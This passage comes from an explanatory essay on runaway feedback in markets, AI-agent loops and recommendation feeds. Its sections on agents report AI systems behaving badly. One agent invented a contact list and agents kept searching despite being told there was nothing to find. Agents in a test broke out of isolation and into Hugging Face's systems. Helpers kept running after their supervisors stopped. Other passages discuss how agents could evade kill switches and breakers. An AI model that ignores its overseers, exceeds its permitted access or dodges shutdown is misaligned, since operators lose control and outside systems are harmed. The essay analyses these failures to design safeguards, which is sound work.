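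They are weaker evidence that the halts changed the course of prices. Nobody can observe how prices would have moved on those four days without the halts, and prices took different paths after trading resumed. The working group consisted of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so its members were assessing rules they had written or traded under. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the paper on the magnet effect, asked in an MIT Sloan article whether the market needed so many pauses during a major fundamental shock.

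The March 2020 halts are also of little use for detecting a magnet effect. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news had built up overnight. The one on 16 March came after one second, before most shares in the index had completed their opening auctions. 18 March was the only day when investors had several hours of trading in which to see a halt coming.

A halt is most likely to help when buyers are willing to correct a fall in prices but need more time to act. On 6 May 2010 a shortage of buyers had pushed E-mini prices away from a level that many people still considered reasonable, so a pause of a few seconds was enough for buyers to return. In March 2020 investors were trying to price a pandemic, and they could not learn how it would end during a 15-minute halt. The advisory committee had similarly doubted in 2011 that a five-second pause would be enough for a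 fall driven by news.

The halts exposed poor coordination between the futures and stock markets. Futures could fall no more than 5% overnight, but share trading would not halt until a 7% drop, so futures prices could not show how much further investors expected the market to fall. CME raised its overnight limit to 7% later that year. It also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares during a market-wide halt, so that share traders would have a price to refer to.

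### If AI agents start trading

SEC staff (2020) found that automated trading had improved many measures of how well markets work in normal conditions, but that some kinds may worsen periods of unusual market stress. The programs behind the flash crash followed fairly simple rules. AI agents could interpret news, choose a strategy and place orders, which would make their behaviour more flexible and harder to test in advance.

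The main fear is herding. If many firms use the same AI model, or models trained on similar data, their agents may misread an event in the same way and sell together. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of misreading an announcement and selling. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that 20 or more sell is about one in ten million. If they always make the mistake together, there is a 5% chance that all 100 sell. The average number of sellers is five in both cases, so testing each agent alone would not reveal the difference.

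Real agents would fall between these extremes. Firms give them different instructions, portfolios and risk limits, and when one firm is forced to sell, another can buy at a low price. Using the same model makes similar behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

Laboratory evidence is mixed too. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a simple experimental market of a kind in which human traders often create bubbles. Some runs used copies of one model, and others used several competing models. The models generally kept prices closer to the asset's true value than people do, which suggests more correction. But their strategies also varied less, which suggests a greater risk that many traders will be wrong together. The traders also had instructions for calculating the asset's true value, which nobody can do for a real share in a crisis.

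So far, firms seem to have kept such agents away from the final decision to trade. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work, rather than for fully autonomous trading. The Bank expects this could change if AI begins to outperform older trading models in tests. The flash crash is therefore evidence that automated traders can amplify a fall in prices, but not that AI agents have done so.

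In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, proposed measures including stronger circuit breakers, adjusted capital and liquidity requirements, and labels on financial products that use AI. A firm with more capital (its own money) and liquidity (ready cash) can absorb a loss without selling, which lowers the loop gain before a circuit breaker is triggered. This works only if the firm is allowed to use those reserves in a crisis. If it must sell assets to keep them above a required minimum, the requirement can make prices fall further.

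In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) warned that AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. The Bank is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design encourage herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a plan for language models and rule-based programs to manage portfolios under the same controlled conditions, so that researchers can compare their responses. The project had no findings when it launched in June.

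Breeden also suggested investigating circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The threshold for triggering them would be hard to choose, since it's hard to tell from a price fall alone whether a faulty model or bad news caused it. Agents that had learned the threshold might also rush to sell before prices reached it, as human investors may have done in China.

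Another problem with a switch that stopped only AI agents is that it would remove buyers as well as sellers. On 6 May 2010, the market ran short of buyers after trading firms shut down their own systems. If AI agents came to do much of the buying in ordinary times, disconnecting them while prices were falling could make prices fall faster. Pausing trading for everyone, while still accepting orders for the restart, would avoid this problem.

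## Rate limits, budgets and circuit breakers for AI agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. The loop usually ends when the model gives a final answer instead of choosing another action. Most agents work outside financial exchanges, on tasks such as writing code, answering customers and repairing software, and nobody can pause all of them at once. The limits that prevent runaway feedback therefore have to be built into the programs that run the agents or the services they call.

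### How agents run away without an attacker

An agent that stops only when the model gives acceptable output may never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called LiteRAG that asks a model for a plan and asks again if it can't read the reply. The program doesn't limit the number of attempts, so it keeps running as long as the model keeps making the same formatting mistake. A sample assistant from NVIDIA also retries without limit. When the model returns an empty reply, the assistant adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again.

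Each call in such a loop leads to exactly one more, so the loop gain is 1. The number of calls per minute stays constant, but the cost of each call may rise. Agents commonly send the whole conversation with every call, and AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 55,000 tokens in total over ten rounds and about 5 million over 100. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, but it still grows.

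Agents that hand work to one another can also reinforce one another's mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and each lost more than eight hours of work before someone ended the search.

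The gain, meaning the average number of further calls that each call causes, can rise above 1 when a failed call launches several more. Suppose a call fails with probability 0.4 and each failure launches three more calls, as when an agent asks three helpers to try different approaches. Each call then leads to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 further calls on average, so the expected total grows without limit. If each failure launches only two more calls, the gain is 0.8 and the total averages five calls for each original one.

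If each failed call is retried with one new call, the gain equals the failure rate, so it cannot exceed 1. Retries at several layers are more dangerous because they multiply. If a tool, the agent that uses it and the agent's supervisor each make three attempts, a single request to a dead service becomes 27 calls.

These calculations use a fixed failure rate, but a busy service fails more often. If each failure triggers two more calls, a failure rate of 0.4 gives a gain of 0.8, and the loop settles. If the extra calls push the failure rate to 0.55, the gain rises to 1.1 and the loop runs away.

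The overload can also outlast its cause. Suppose a service completes 100 calls a minute and rejects the rest, agents make 90 new calls a minute, and each rejection leads to two more calls in the next minute. After a burst of 108 calls in one minute, calls fall to 106, 102 and 94 in the following minutes, then return to 90. After a burst of 112, they rise to 114, 118, 126, 142, 174 and 238. By then the service is rejecting more than half of all calls, although it could handle the 90 new ones. With one retry per rejection, calls would return to 90 a minute within three minutes of the same burst.

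Engineers call this a retry storm, and a test at normal load would not reveal it.

### Unlimited loops in published code

To find out how often developers leave such loops open, Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 public projects that use AI agents. Their scanner, which they described in July 2026, reads Python code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. It translates each project into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, stored data and limits. This is necessary because every framework, or toolkit for building agents, expresses them differently.
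2. It draws a graph of which step can lead to which, including links that the framework creates out of sight, and picks out the cycles.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeat an expensive step or keep adding to stored data.
4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.
5. A language model filters out the cases that look harmless.

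The first four steps left 340 candidates, and the filter cut them to 74. The researchers then read the code for each one and confirmed 68 unlimited loops in 47 projects. LangGraph accounted for 23 and AutoGen for 22. LlamaIndex had six, LangChain five, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK four each, Google ADK three and Semantic Kernel one. The counts don't measure the frameworks' relative risk, since a popular framework appears in more projects.

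Unlimited retries were the most common pattern (17 cases), followed by repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). In 19 of the 68 cases, the loop also kept adding to the model's context, the text the model must process on each call.

Fewer than one project in a hundred had a confirmed loop, but the true share is probably higher. The researchers found seven more cases when they checked alerts from two simpler detection methods. The scanner also cannot detect an agent that makes no progress for reasons that don't show in the code. However, the researchers confirmed these loops by reading the code, so the count covers programs that could run without limit, whether or not they ever did.

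All eight frameworks let developers limit repetition, but the limit fails if developers put it in the wrong place. For example, capping an agent at ten turns doesn't stop an outer loop from restarting it whenever an evaluator rejects its answer. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend that frameworks apply a default budget to the whole loop and warn developers about any cycle the budget doesn't cover. They advise developers to cap steps, retries, running time and conversation size, and never to rely on the model to stop by itself.

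### Rate limits that adapt to load

A step cap ends a loop, while a rate limit slows it down. Programmers often write rate limits as a "token bucket", whose tokens are permits to act and have nothing to do with fragments of text. One for an AI agent might work like this:

1. The bucket starts full, with 20 permits.
2. The program adds two permits every second and discards any above 20.
3. Each call uses up one permit.
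4. When the bucket is empty, further calls wait or fail.

The agent can make 20 calls in a burst, which is useful for ordinary work, but no more than 140 in any one minute.

The handling of refused calls matters as much as the limit itself, because an agent that retries immediately after each refusal creates new load. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a specification for giving agents access to business software, requires rate limits with a standard refusal message and recommends that the message include how long to wait. It also requires a unique key for each intended change. If an agent requests a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent can repeat the request with the same key, and the server will recognise the key and not pay twice. This makes retries much less harmful, though it doesn't reduce their number.

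A fixed limit is too generous when a service is struggling and too strict when it is idle. The usual remedy is a method called additive increase and multiplicative decrease, which computers on the internet use to avoid congesting the network. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *HIVEMIND*, applied it to agents. They had started 11 coding agents on one shared account, and three died from connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. Their program, HiveMind, sits between the agents and the AI service and adjusts how many calls may be in progress at once:

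if the average response time is on target: new limit = old limit + 0.5

if it is too slow, or a call fails: new limit = old limit × 0.5

The limit on simultaneous calls stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. If the limit starts at eight, one failure cuts it to four, and eight good readings in a row bring it back to eight. Cutting the limit sharply relieves an overloaded service quickly, and raising it slowly tests for spare capacity without causing another overload.

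This is negative feedback, so it can over-correct. HiveMind's published steps halve the limit after every failure. If one moment of overload makes three calls fail, the limit drops from eight to one, although a single cut might have been enough. The average response time covers a window of past calls, so it can stay high after the service recovers and cause further cuts.

HiveMind handles retries itself. It doubles the wait before each retry and adds a random delay of up to one second so that agents don't all return together. With a starting wait of one second, successive waits fall between 1 and 2 seconds, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, up to a maximum. Because the random delay doesn't grow with the wait, ten agents that failed at the same moment would all retry within a second of one another if HiveMind didn't also make retries queue for a free slot.

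Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind mainly against a simulated AI service. When five agents ran, none failed, with or without HiveMind. In the other six scenarios, which had 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of agents failed without it and 0% to 18% failed with it.

The comparison overstates HiveMind's benefit because the simulated agents gave up at the first error that reached them, whereas ordinary software often retries a few times. Seven of 11 agents failed when the researchers switched off only HiveMind's retries, and one failed when they switched off only the adaptive limit. One failure is too few to interpret, because the complete system lost two of 11 agents in one run of the same scenario and none in another. The tests therefore support coordinated retries much more strongly than the adaptive limit. A further trial on two real servers produced no failures with or without HiveMind,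 so it showed only that the program adds little delay.

Retrying is thus both the main cause of the storms and the most useful protection in these tests, depending on whether each agent or a shared program decides when to retry. A shared program can detect that ten agents have failed at once and let them back in gradually, which an individual agent can't do because it detects only its own failure.

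### Breakers for failing calls

HiveMind also contains a circuit breaker, a common device in software that depends on other services. It has three states, with names borrowed from electrical circuits:

- **Closed:** calls pass through, and the breaker counts how many fail. It opens when it has seen at least 20 calls and half or more have failed.
- **Open:** the breaker refuses every call immediately and tells the agent when to try again. The struggling service gets a rest.
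- **Half-open:** after ten seconds, the breaker lets one call through as a test. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

The half-open state prevents a new overload when the breaker closes. If the breaker went straight from open to closed, all the waiting agents would call at once. For the same reason, HiveMind ties the breaker to the adaptive limit, so that only a few calls can be in progress when normal service resumes.

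However, this kind of breaker reacts only to errors, and an agent can do a lot of damage without causing any. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives the example of an agent that maintains a company's software. A program keeps failing because the database it relies on is faulty. The agent keeps restarting the program, which makes the disruption worse. Every restart command succeeds, so a breaker that counts failed commands doesn't stop the agent.

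### Budgets, and breakers for useless actions

Podala Narasimha proposes two further dampers for this case. The first is a set of budgets for each agent and each session, covering tool calls, changes made within a given time, tokens and money. A rate limit alone doesn't cap the total number of calls. At two calls a second, an agent that gets stuck on a Friday evening can make about 345,000 calls by Sunday evening. A budget of 500 calls would stop it in just over four minutes.

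HiveMind implements token budgets for agents. It warns an agent that has used 85% of its budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's progress and stops it. Saving progress matters because an agent with a long task can reach the limit just as a stuck one can, and without its saved work it would have to spend the same money again. The budget also needs to cover everything the agent starts. If each new helper gets a fresh budget, an agent can increase its total by creating helpers.

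The second damper is a circuit breaker that stops the agent when an action doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. If an alarm about failed payments led the agent to restart a program, the breaker would compare the failure rate before and after the restart. If the rate had not fallen, the breaker would stop the agent and pass the problem to a person. It would also stop an agent that repeatedly failed to repair the same item or repeatedly tried to do something forbidden.

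This limit is closer to the engineers' rule than the others are, because it tests whether the agent's actions oppose the disturbance or add to it. Rate limits and budgets restrict helpful and harmful restarts equally.

The comparison is difficult because failure rates also rise and fall on their own. A useless restart will appear to help about half the time, and three times in a row about one time in eight. A repair may also need several minutes to take effect, so a breaker that checks too early stops agents that were succeeding, while one that waits too long may let the agent act again first. The agent must not be able to change the signal directly, because it could then silence an alarm without fixing the fault. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unknown how often such a breaker would open at the right moment.

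### Limits for whole populations of agents

Agents can overload a service together even when each one stays within its own limit. A hundred agents limited to two calls a second each can send 200 calls a second to a service built for 100. Agents can also deplete a shared resource together. Reid and colleagues cite a simulation called GovSim, in which language models drew on a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models used it up quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

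Groups of agents can also do things that nobody saw the agents do separately. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work alone in an internal security test communicated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes limiting runaway feedback at the points where agents interact. It describes hypothetical markets in which agents buy services from one another inside a controlled environment. Monitors would watch for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools at an unusual rate.

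The market would respond in tiers. It would first raise the cost of transactions, or apply rate limits to the fastest agents or to one part of the market. If that failed, it could pause all non-essential activity until someone had worked out what was wrong. Separately, if agents started producing other agents too quickly or suddenly became much more capable, the market would isolate them and restrict their resources.

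Tiers make a wrong decision less harmful. An operator who can only do nothing or stop everything will hesitate, and a loop with a gain above 1 grows in the meantime. A small increase in costs is easier to justify on weak evidence. The paper also suggests a permanent tiny tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage rapid-fire negotiation and spam. The tax would lower the loop gain all the time and need no alarm, but it would also burden useful transactions. The paper acknowledges that the tax has drawbacks.

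Reid and colleagues consider agents that belong to different organisations and share a marketplace. In one of their examples, many people use agents to find the cheapest energy supplier. When a supplier cuts its price slightly, a huge number of agents switch to it at once. The supplier then raises its price to cope with the demand, and they all leave for the next one. Each agent responds reasonably to the price, but their combined response is far too large. Negative feedback produces growing swings like these when its gain is below −1.

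The framework, published in August 2026, recommends mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. It also recommends monitoring the whole population of agents for signs that they are moving together, with tiered circuit breakers to slow or pause them. The marketplace operator would have to do this monitoring, because each company sees only its own agents.

Mandatory delays could backfire if agents can't change their decisions while they wait. An agent that must commit to a supplier a day before switching acts on day-old prices, and corrections based on old information tend to make swings larger. A cooling-off period avoids this problem because the agent can still cancel. If thousands of agents choose the same supplier, they can see its new price before any of them has switched.

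Reid and colleagues say that agents must not know the thresholds of breakers that protect a shared resource, or they will exploit them. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which may cause the magnet effect. But secret thresholds become less secret over time, since agents learn something about where the threshold is from every halt.

The proposals for tiered breakers in agent markets and for mandatory delays include no test results. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that suitable thresholds are hard to set even for single agents. They would be harder to set for a whole market, because a sharp rise in transactions could be the start of a runaway loop or a busy day.

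### Switching agents off

The bluntest control is a kill switch, which can be simple for a single agent in a well-designed system. Podala Narasimha recommends letting an agent reach other systems only through a gateway that checks its identity. An operator can then stop the agent from acting by cancelling that identity, even if its program is still running.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies with the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting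 the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. In *AI already too powerful*, Lieu describes shutdown as a last resort after lesser restrictions, similar to the tiers the DeepMind researchers propose.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill covering AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. They could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the year.

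The bill might not have applied to the July break-in that prompted it. The break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The revenue requirement could also exclude a new system during its first year on sale, when its operators have the least experience with it.

A government order is a slow damper because someone has to notice the problem, report it, consult other departments and issue the order. The report alone is allowed to take 15 days, and something that doubles every day grows more than 30,000-fold in that time. Officials could act sooner if they heard sooner, but requiring the company to maintain a working switch is probably more useful than giving officials the power to order its use, because the company can act within minutes.

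Critics doubt that even this would help much. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly against a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only what the law required instead of competing to be safer. That danger is real if the law accepts a switch that exists only on paper, but the objection is weaker if companies must regularly prove they can use the switch.

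Other objections apply to any kill switch, whoever controls it. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could disrupt essential services that depend on it. When a company uses AI inside software bought from someone else, it is also unclear who should decide to shut the model down. The supplier can stop the model but may not know what depends on it, while the customer knows what depends on it but may be unable to stop it.

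No single switch can shut down every agent. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, compared the idea to shutting down the internet worldwide. People run agents on many models from many suppliers, and a developer cannot turn off copies of a model that others have downloaded. A national shutdown power would therefore work only on systems that a known company still operates. Rebholz advises organisations to control their own agents and defend themselves against other people's.

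Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests giving agents passwords or keys that expire, so that the agents cannot work indefinitely. This works like a watchdog timer, but the protection disappears if the agent can renew its own credentials.

An organisation needs to know that its off switch for agents works. Homeland Security Newswire recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost their access and are inactive, rather than relying on the agents' own reports. The drill should include agents working as a team, because stopping the one in charge may not stop the others. Reid and colleagues describe supervisors that shut down while the helpers they had started kept running unnoticed. Tomašev and colleagues call for systems that track every task an agent has passed to others, so that an order to stop can reach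 every agent involved.

A drill can also reveal which services fail when the agents stop and whether staff can take over. It should include the restart, because unfinished work piles up during a halt, and if all the agents resume at once, they can overload the same services again. Restarting a few agents at a time, much as a half-open circuit breaker allows a single test call, lets the operator check that the original fault is gone before the full load returns.

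## Recommendation feeds that train on the engagement they cause

A market crash or a retry storm is obvious while it is happening. A recommendation feed can amplify its own effects for months while the company that runs it sees only rising use. The loop has three steps:

1. A recommender system predicts how likely a user is to respond to each available post or video, and shows the ones with the best scores.
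2. The user watches, likes, shares or scrolls past.
3. The company uses this engagement as training data, and the updated system ranks the next batch.

The training data have a gap, because users can respond only to what the system shows them. A system that never shows someone chess videos gets no evidence that they would enjoy one. Engagement also brings in advertising revenue, so a damper that reduces it costs the company money. (Developers who tune chatbots on users' approval face a similar temptation.)

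Three quantities can grow in this loop, and people often confuse them:

- Exposure is the share of one person's feed that a topic takes up.
- Taste is how much that person would like the topic if they came across it.
- Popularity is how much attention one item gets from all users together.

A recommender system can show someone more of a topic even when their taste hasn't changed. When a keen cook joins a platform, a good system soon shows more cooking videos, and the increase stops once the system's estimate matches the cook's real interest. This is negative feedback, since each response reduces the system's error. The feedback becomes positive if watching the videos makes the cook want more of them, because the recommendations then increase the interest that the system is trying to match.

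### A model of drifting taste

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, a paper by researchers at Harvard and Facebook, worked out what happens when taste does move. Their model describes each item and each user with a list of numbers, such as how much comedy a film contains and how much the user likes comedy. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score, s. At a score of zero, the system predicts a 50% chance that the user will like the item, and the chance rises with the score:

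predicted chance of a like = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The system picks each item with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score, so it favours high scores. When β is large, the feed consists almost entirely of top-scoring items, and lowering β makes lower-scoring items appear more often.

Users in the model always lean slightly further than the system predicts:

actual chance of a like = predicted chance + γ × drift

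The user's sensitivity, γ, lies between 0 and 1. Drift has the same sign as the item's score. It is largest at moderate scores, because people with firm opinions rarely change them. After each response, the system adjusts its estimate of the user to reduce its prediction error.

Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, if the items are varied enough, the only resting point of this process is a user with no preferences. That point is unstable. From any other start, the average update strengthens the estimated preferences in every round.

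A small example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a platform offers only cooking and football videos, and the model treats the two topics as opposites. A user's leaning, u, is the score of every cooking video, and −u is the score of every football video. With γ = 0.2 and the learning rate from the paper's main simulations, the average update becomes:

next u = u × (1 + 0.466 × e^(−u²) / (1 + e^u))

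The 0.466 is γ times 2.33, a constant in the paper's drift formula. The user below starts out almost indifferent.

| Round | Leaning u | Growth in next round | Chance of liking a cooking video | Cooking's share of feed, β = 1 | Cooking's share of feed, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 22% | 55% | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 19% | 61% | 63% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 12% | 71% | 75% | 90% |
| 20 | 1.12 | 3% | 79% | 90% | 99% |
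| 100 | 1.9 | 0.2% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |

The loop gain starts at 1.22, so the leaning runs away, but by round 100 it has almost stopped growing. Taste never reaches a stable resting point in this example, but that is less alarming than it sounds because most of the change happens in the first 20 rounds.

A feed can become more extreme than the user's taste. With the steeper ranking, cooking fills 90% of the feed in round 10, although the user would still enjoy 29% of the football videos. In this example β has no effect on the leaning, because a rejected football video shifts the estimate as much as a liked cooking video. In the paper's larger simulations, which used 100,000 invented items as well as real film and song ratings, steeper ranking also made feeds narrow faster. More sensitive users drifted further, and slower updates to the user estimate kept the feed more varied.

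The model does not account for boredom. If the user also lost 10% of their leaning each round, u would settle at about 0.67, with cooking at 79% of the feed for β = 1. If they lost 25%, the leaning would die away, because drift adds at most 23% a round. With γ at zero, the estimate would on average stay where it was. Whether preferences grow or settle depends on how strongly exposure shifts taste and how quickly interest fades. Kalimeris and colleagues assumed a formula for the effect of exposure and left out fading interest, so their proof shows only that feeds could amplify taste.

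### How far TikTok's feed narrows

Measuring how a feed changes is easier than measuring how its users change. Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, ran 42 automated accounts on TikTok's "For You" feed between June and August 2024. Fourteen simulated an interest in gaming, 14 in food and 14 in both. A language model compared each video's description and hashtags with the account's interest. If they matched, the account liked the video, watched it again and followed its creator. Otherwise it moved on after 5% to 10% of the video.

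On average, the feed began to favour the chosen topic after about 66 videos for gaming accounts and 140 for food accounts. Over the whole run, which usually lasted about a week, gaming made up 67.4% of the videos shown to gaming accounts, and food 52.3% of those shown to food accounts. Gaming usually made up less than 5% of what food accounts saw. Accounts that saw more of their own topic also saw fewer new hashtags.

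This is strong amplification, but gaming did not fill the feed. About a third of the videos shown across the gaming accounts were off-topic, though some individual accounts saw more than 90% gaming. The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after any other video, so the latest video made hardly any difference to the next. Baumann and colleagues leave open whether the share of gaming videos would have stayed level, risen or oscillated after the first week.

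Automated accounts have no tastes for the feed to change, so the experiment measures only exposure. They also respond far more consistently than people do. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of real TikTok data in which 30% to 50% of the content was personalized. Such numbers may become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated an earlier audit after three years and found that the situation had changed significantly.

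### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing, and the attempt also tested the whole feedback loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed.

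Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 in a control group. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. Yet during the campaign, the boosted group's average night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, night use was still up by 3.6%. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks. Viewing of live streams, which the ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

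According to the researchers, the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and rarely showed them such videos, so it had no data to correct the mistake. The reminders supplied that data, and the system changed its recommendations. In the weeks after the campaign, topics that often appeared alongside celebrity videos gained a little exposure. Games, for example, rose from 3.9% to about 4.1% of the feed, while the shares for books and cars fell.

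Luo and colleagues inferred this retraining from the feeds and did not observe it directly. Celebrity videos gained less than games did, which is odd if the cause was an underestimated interest in celebrities. Users who stayed up later during the campaign may also have kept the habit, although habit alone wouldn't explain why the mix of topics changed. The numbers imply that receiving a reminder because of the boost raised a user's night use by 93%, which is a large effect to attribute to one video of under 30 seconds.

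Whatever the mechanism, the effect faded from about 14% in the campaign week to no more than 7% afterwards, and then to 3.6%. A feedback loop with a gain between 0 and 1 responds this way to a single disturbance. The result is good evidence that a brief change to a feed can have effects that outlast the change, but it shows no sign of runaway feedback.

### Popularity, and recommenders built on language models

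Outside researchers rarely get years of internal platform data, so they mostly use simulations to study how popularity grows. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) trained eight recommender systems on records from Amazon and the music service Last.fm. They then simulated two years of user choices, retraining the systems every month, and varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always.

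On the Amazon data, purchases became concentrated on fewer products when users followed recommendations more often. The Gini coefficient measures this concentration, and is 0 when all products sell equally and close to 1 when a few account for almost all sales. For the most strongly affected system, it rose from 0.71 when users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. On the Last.fm data, it changed much less. In both cases, concentration grew more slowly over time and seemed to be approaching a limit.

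The "diversity paradox" of the title is an earlier finding that recommendations broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what people consume as a group. Simulated users who relied more on recommendations had more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm. But each user's variety fell over the two years, even if they never followed a recommendation, so the recommender system cannot be the only cause. When simulated users chose for themselves, 80% of their options were generally popular items or their own past favourites, which would narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

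Some newer recommender systems use language models to write user profiles, invent extra training examples or choose items directly. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) tested three such systems over five rounds of recommendation and retraining. The recommendations shifted further towards popular items over the rounds. On a set of film ratings, the language model that wrote profiles got 93% of users' occupations wrong, describing many as film critics, and retraining didn't correct this.

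The main version of the test assumed that users consumed everything the system recommended. This removes the most obvious negative feedback, a user's ability to ignore a bad suggestion, so the results are a worst case. For the system that chose items directly, recall (the share of users' real choices that it recommended) fell by up to 6% over the five rounds on the film data. When real choices made up half of the new data, recall rose by 24%.

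Park and colleagues also checked which item in a user's history the model weighted most heavily. For 86% to 92% of users, it was one of the system's own earlier recommendations. When half the data was real, the share fell to between 45% and 65%. Halving the number of recommended items in the history would lower that share considerably anyway, so the change in recall is better evidence that real choices limit such a loop.

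### Do feeds change political opinions?

Researchers working with Meta during the 2020 American election replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In two related experiments described in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not make them less polarized, and neither did showing them fewer reshared posts.

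These large, careful studies count against the idea that ranked feeds constantly push people to extremes. But they mostly tested the effect of removing a feature from people who had used it for years. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% of them had been using the ranked feed, the default.

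| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point, not significant |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points, not significant |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points, not significant |

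The changes are in percentage points, compared with similar users who kept their existing feed. Switching the ranking on also increased engagement. Neither switch significantly affected party allegiance or hostility between supporters of the two parties.

Switching the algorithm off therefore didn't have the opposite effect to switching it on. Gauthier and colleagues found a plausible reason in the accounts that people followed. The ranked feed promoted conservative content, and some users began to follow conservative activists they saw there. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so turning off the algorithm stops the feedback loop but leaves those activists in the feed.

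However, nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two columns describe different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may have been easier to influence or had more new content left to encounter. It is reasonable to infer that the effect persists, but an experiment that switched the same people twice would test this better.

Experiments on individuals can also miss effects on the whole platform. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that participants switched to a chronological feed still see posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. The effect might be larger if everyone switched.

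### Limiting what the feed shows

Measures to damp a feed's feedback loop act at different points in the loop, and the most direct ones reduce exposure. Kalimeris and colleagues tested one on Facebook's video recommendations, for users whose feeds had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity over a week. Facebook's rules allowed these videos, but the system multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for the treatment group. The test ran for three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group.

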